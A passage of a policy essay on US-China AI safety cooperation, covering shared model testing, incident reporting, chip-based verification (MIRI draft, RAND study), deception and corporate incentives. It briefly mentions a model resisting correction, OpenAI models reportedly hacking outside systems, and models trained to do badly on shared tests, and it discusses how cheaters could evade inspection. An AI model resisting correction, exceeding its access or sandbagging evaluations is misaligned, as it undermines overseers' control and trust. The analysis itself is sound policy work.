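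In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods would help because a government has less reason to doubt results it has produced itself. The two governments still lack a test that both accept as evidence about systems more powerful than today's. They could agree beforehand on a result that would alarm them, such as a model resisting correction in some specified way. Otherwise each can dismiss a failure as a fault in one company's product. The finding also has to reach the people who decide. Kissinger's staff presented the scientists' doubts about biological weapons to Nixon, whereas Trump has compared similar doubts about AI to hoaxes.

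A damaging accident might persuade leaders who ignore experiments. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major American legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident. Smaller incidents have already happened, and the government responded with a voluntary pact. Basu describes the months before the White House accord as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and writes that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems after executives dismissed internal warnings.

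The Sverdlovsk accident gives little reason to rely on this. Soviet officials hid its cause for years, so it could not serve as shared evidence. A government that lost control of an AI system would have similar reasons to hide it, and its rival might conclude only that that government's engineers were careless. The incident channel would help if each side reported its failures promptly and in enough detail for the other to learn from them.

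Rising costs helped to limit missile defence, since senators would not pay for everything the Pentagon wanted. AI companies are also spending enormous sums. Superville and Tang report that American communities are trying to block data centres over electricity bills, farmland and water, and that politicians of both parties are distancing themselves from the projects. This could slow construction. But AI brings in revenue that can pay for the next model, whereas interceptors earned nothing. Private investors also supply most of the American money, so Congress cannot stop the spending simply by refusing to fund it. Cost could therefore slow AI development, but it has not yet persuaded either government that a lead isn't worth the money.

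Trusted contact between scientists exists on a small scale. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. At their meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, were among the signatories of a call for verifiable limits on dangerous AI behaviour. Like the Pugwash scientists, these researchers can discuss ideas before their governments are ready to endorse them.

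They may find it harder to inform their governments, though, because many of the people who know most about the best systems work for companies that keep their methods secret. American complaints about Chinese distillation make this harder still. The White House issued a memorandum on the subject before the May summit, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. A researcher who explains a safety method to a foreign colleague may also be explaining how to build a better model, so companies and security agencies are most likely to forbid the conversations that would be most useful.

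Advanced AI has no obvious substitute. Nuclear weapons made it easy for the United States to give up biological weapons, and they still protect both countries against invasion, but they can't write software or discover drugs. Specialised AI systems might provide many of those benefits without becoming superintelligent, which could reduce the gain from superintelligence. China's plan for adopting AI would need little more than good systems that already exist or soon will. But if a more general system did the same work better and more cheaply, a government would need another reason to refuse it, such as fear of losing control. An agreement to share the benefits of safe systems might reduce each side's fear of being left behind, but Trump's preference for not integrating rules this out for now.

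### What verification would have to show

Even if both governments came to believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, each would still want to know that the other was holding back, and each would have to watch its own companies. Verification can show whether anyone is training the kind of system that the parties have agreed not to build, though it cannot reveal what an official privately believes.

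How quickly an inspection system must detect a secret AI project depends on how much advantage the parties think a lead would give. If they expect AI to take decades to change the balance of power, discovering the project after a year would be soon enough. A year would be too late if they think a three-month lead would let the rival disarm them. Two governments that both believe AI is dangerous could therefore still disagree about whether a particular inspection system is good enough.

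Most proposals start with chips, because advanced AI needs many of them and only a few companies make them. In 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. The researchers thought that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that later advances could weaken it.

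Suppose, for example, that training a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips running for 100 days. Someone with 10,000 hidden chips would need 1,000 days, which gives inspectors almost three years to find them. But if better methods cut the computing required by two-thirds each year, a cheater who started two years later could finish in about 111 days with the same chips. Inspectors would then have to detect smaller stockpiles or find them sooner. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although research is much harder to observe.

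In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined how states could check compliance with rules covering thousands of advanced chips without exposing the models running on them. They found six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several methods at once. If three independent checks each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance of escaping all three would be about 6 per cent.

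Many of these devices do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined opponent. They would also have to solve the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspection can expose the inspected side to attack. An inspector inside a data centre might steal a model or learn how to sabotage the building. A device that reported only whether a training run exceeded the limit would reveal less, much as the sensor at a Soviet missile factory did. But each government would need to be sure the other had not hidden something else in it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. This suggests that China would not accept monitoring built into American chips unless its own engineers could examine it, and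 the United States would presumably demand the same of Chinese chips.

Counting chips also doesn't show what a finished model can do. Fujimoto and Benz note that research on the inner workings of AI systems has not yet produced evidence that experts generally accept as conclusive. They point to confidence-building measures as a more modest start, in which states share information to reduce risk without agreeing to limits. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are examples. They might make a later agreement easier, but neither would detect a hidden training run.

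### Deception and people who profit from the race

Each government suspects that the other's talk of safety is a tactic. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI in September because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten controls on China anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). Many Americans suspect that China raises safety in order to get chips. The Carnegie Endowment calls this bargain "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls in return for Chinese cooperation. A pause proposed by the leading AI power could also look like an attempt to keep its rival in second place, as Meselson thought the ban on biological weapons might have looked to Moscow.

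Deception could make this worse. A government could falsely report through the incident channel that a promising method had proved uncontrollable, hoping its rival would abandon it. It could train a model to do badly in shared tests, or keep its best model secret and submit an older one. Intelligence agencies could also undermine an AI agreement without the negotiators knowing, as the American double agent's reports undercut Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

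Reports that both sides can reproduce are the best protection against deception, because the recipient does not have to trust the sender. A government can also make its statements more believable by making a sacrifice that a deceiver would avoid, such as letting outsiders watch it shut down a training run.

Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion on the day of the White House accord. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose catastrophic risks. Such valuations make sense only if investors expect advanced AI to be enormously profitable. A company may also gain by telling its government that a rival is close behind, because this strengthens the case for subsidies, military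 contracts and light regulation. Defence contractors that have partnered with AI companies have a similar interest.

Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-interested. Self-interest is plausible, since a company in front might well benefit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. That charge is less convincing when a company makes a sacrifice itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run by six weeks, though that sacrifice is small compared with giving up a model.

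Officials who have staked their careers on winning an AI race will be slow to conclude that winning is worth little, and a president who has claimed credit for a lead would have to explain why he was giving it up. Few people's careers or fortunes depended on biological weapons in 1969, whereas some of the world's richest companies now back advanced AI. Those companies employ many of the experts a government would have to ask whether a lead was worth having.
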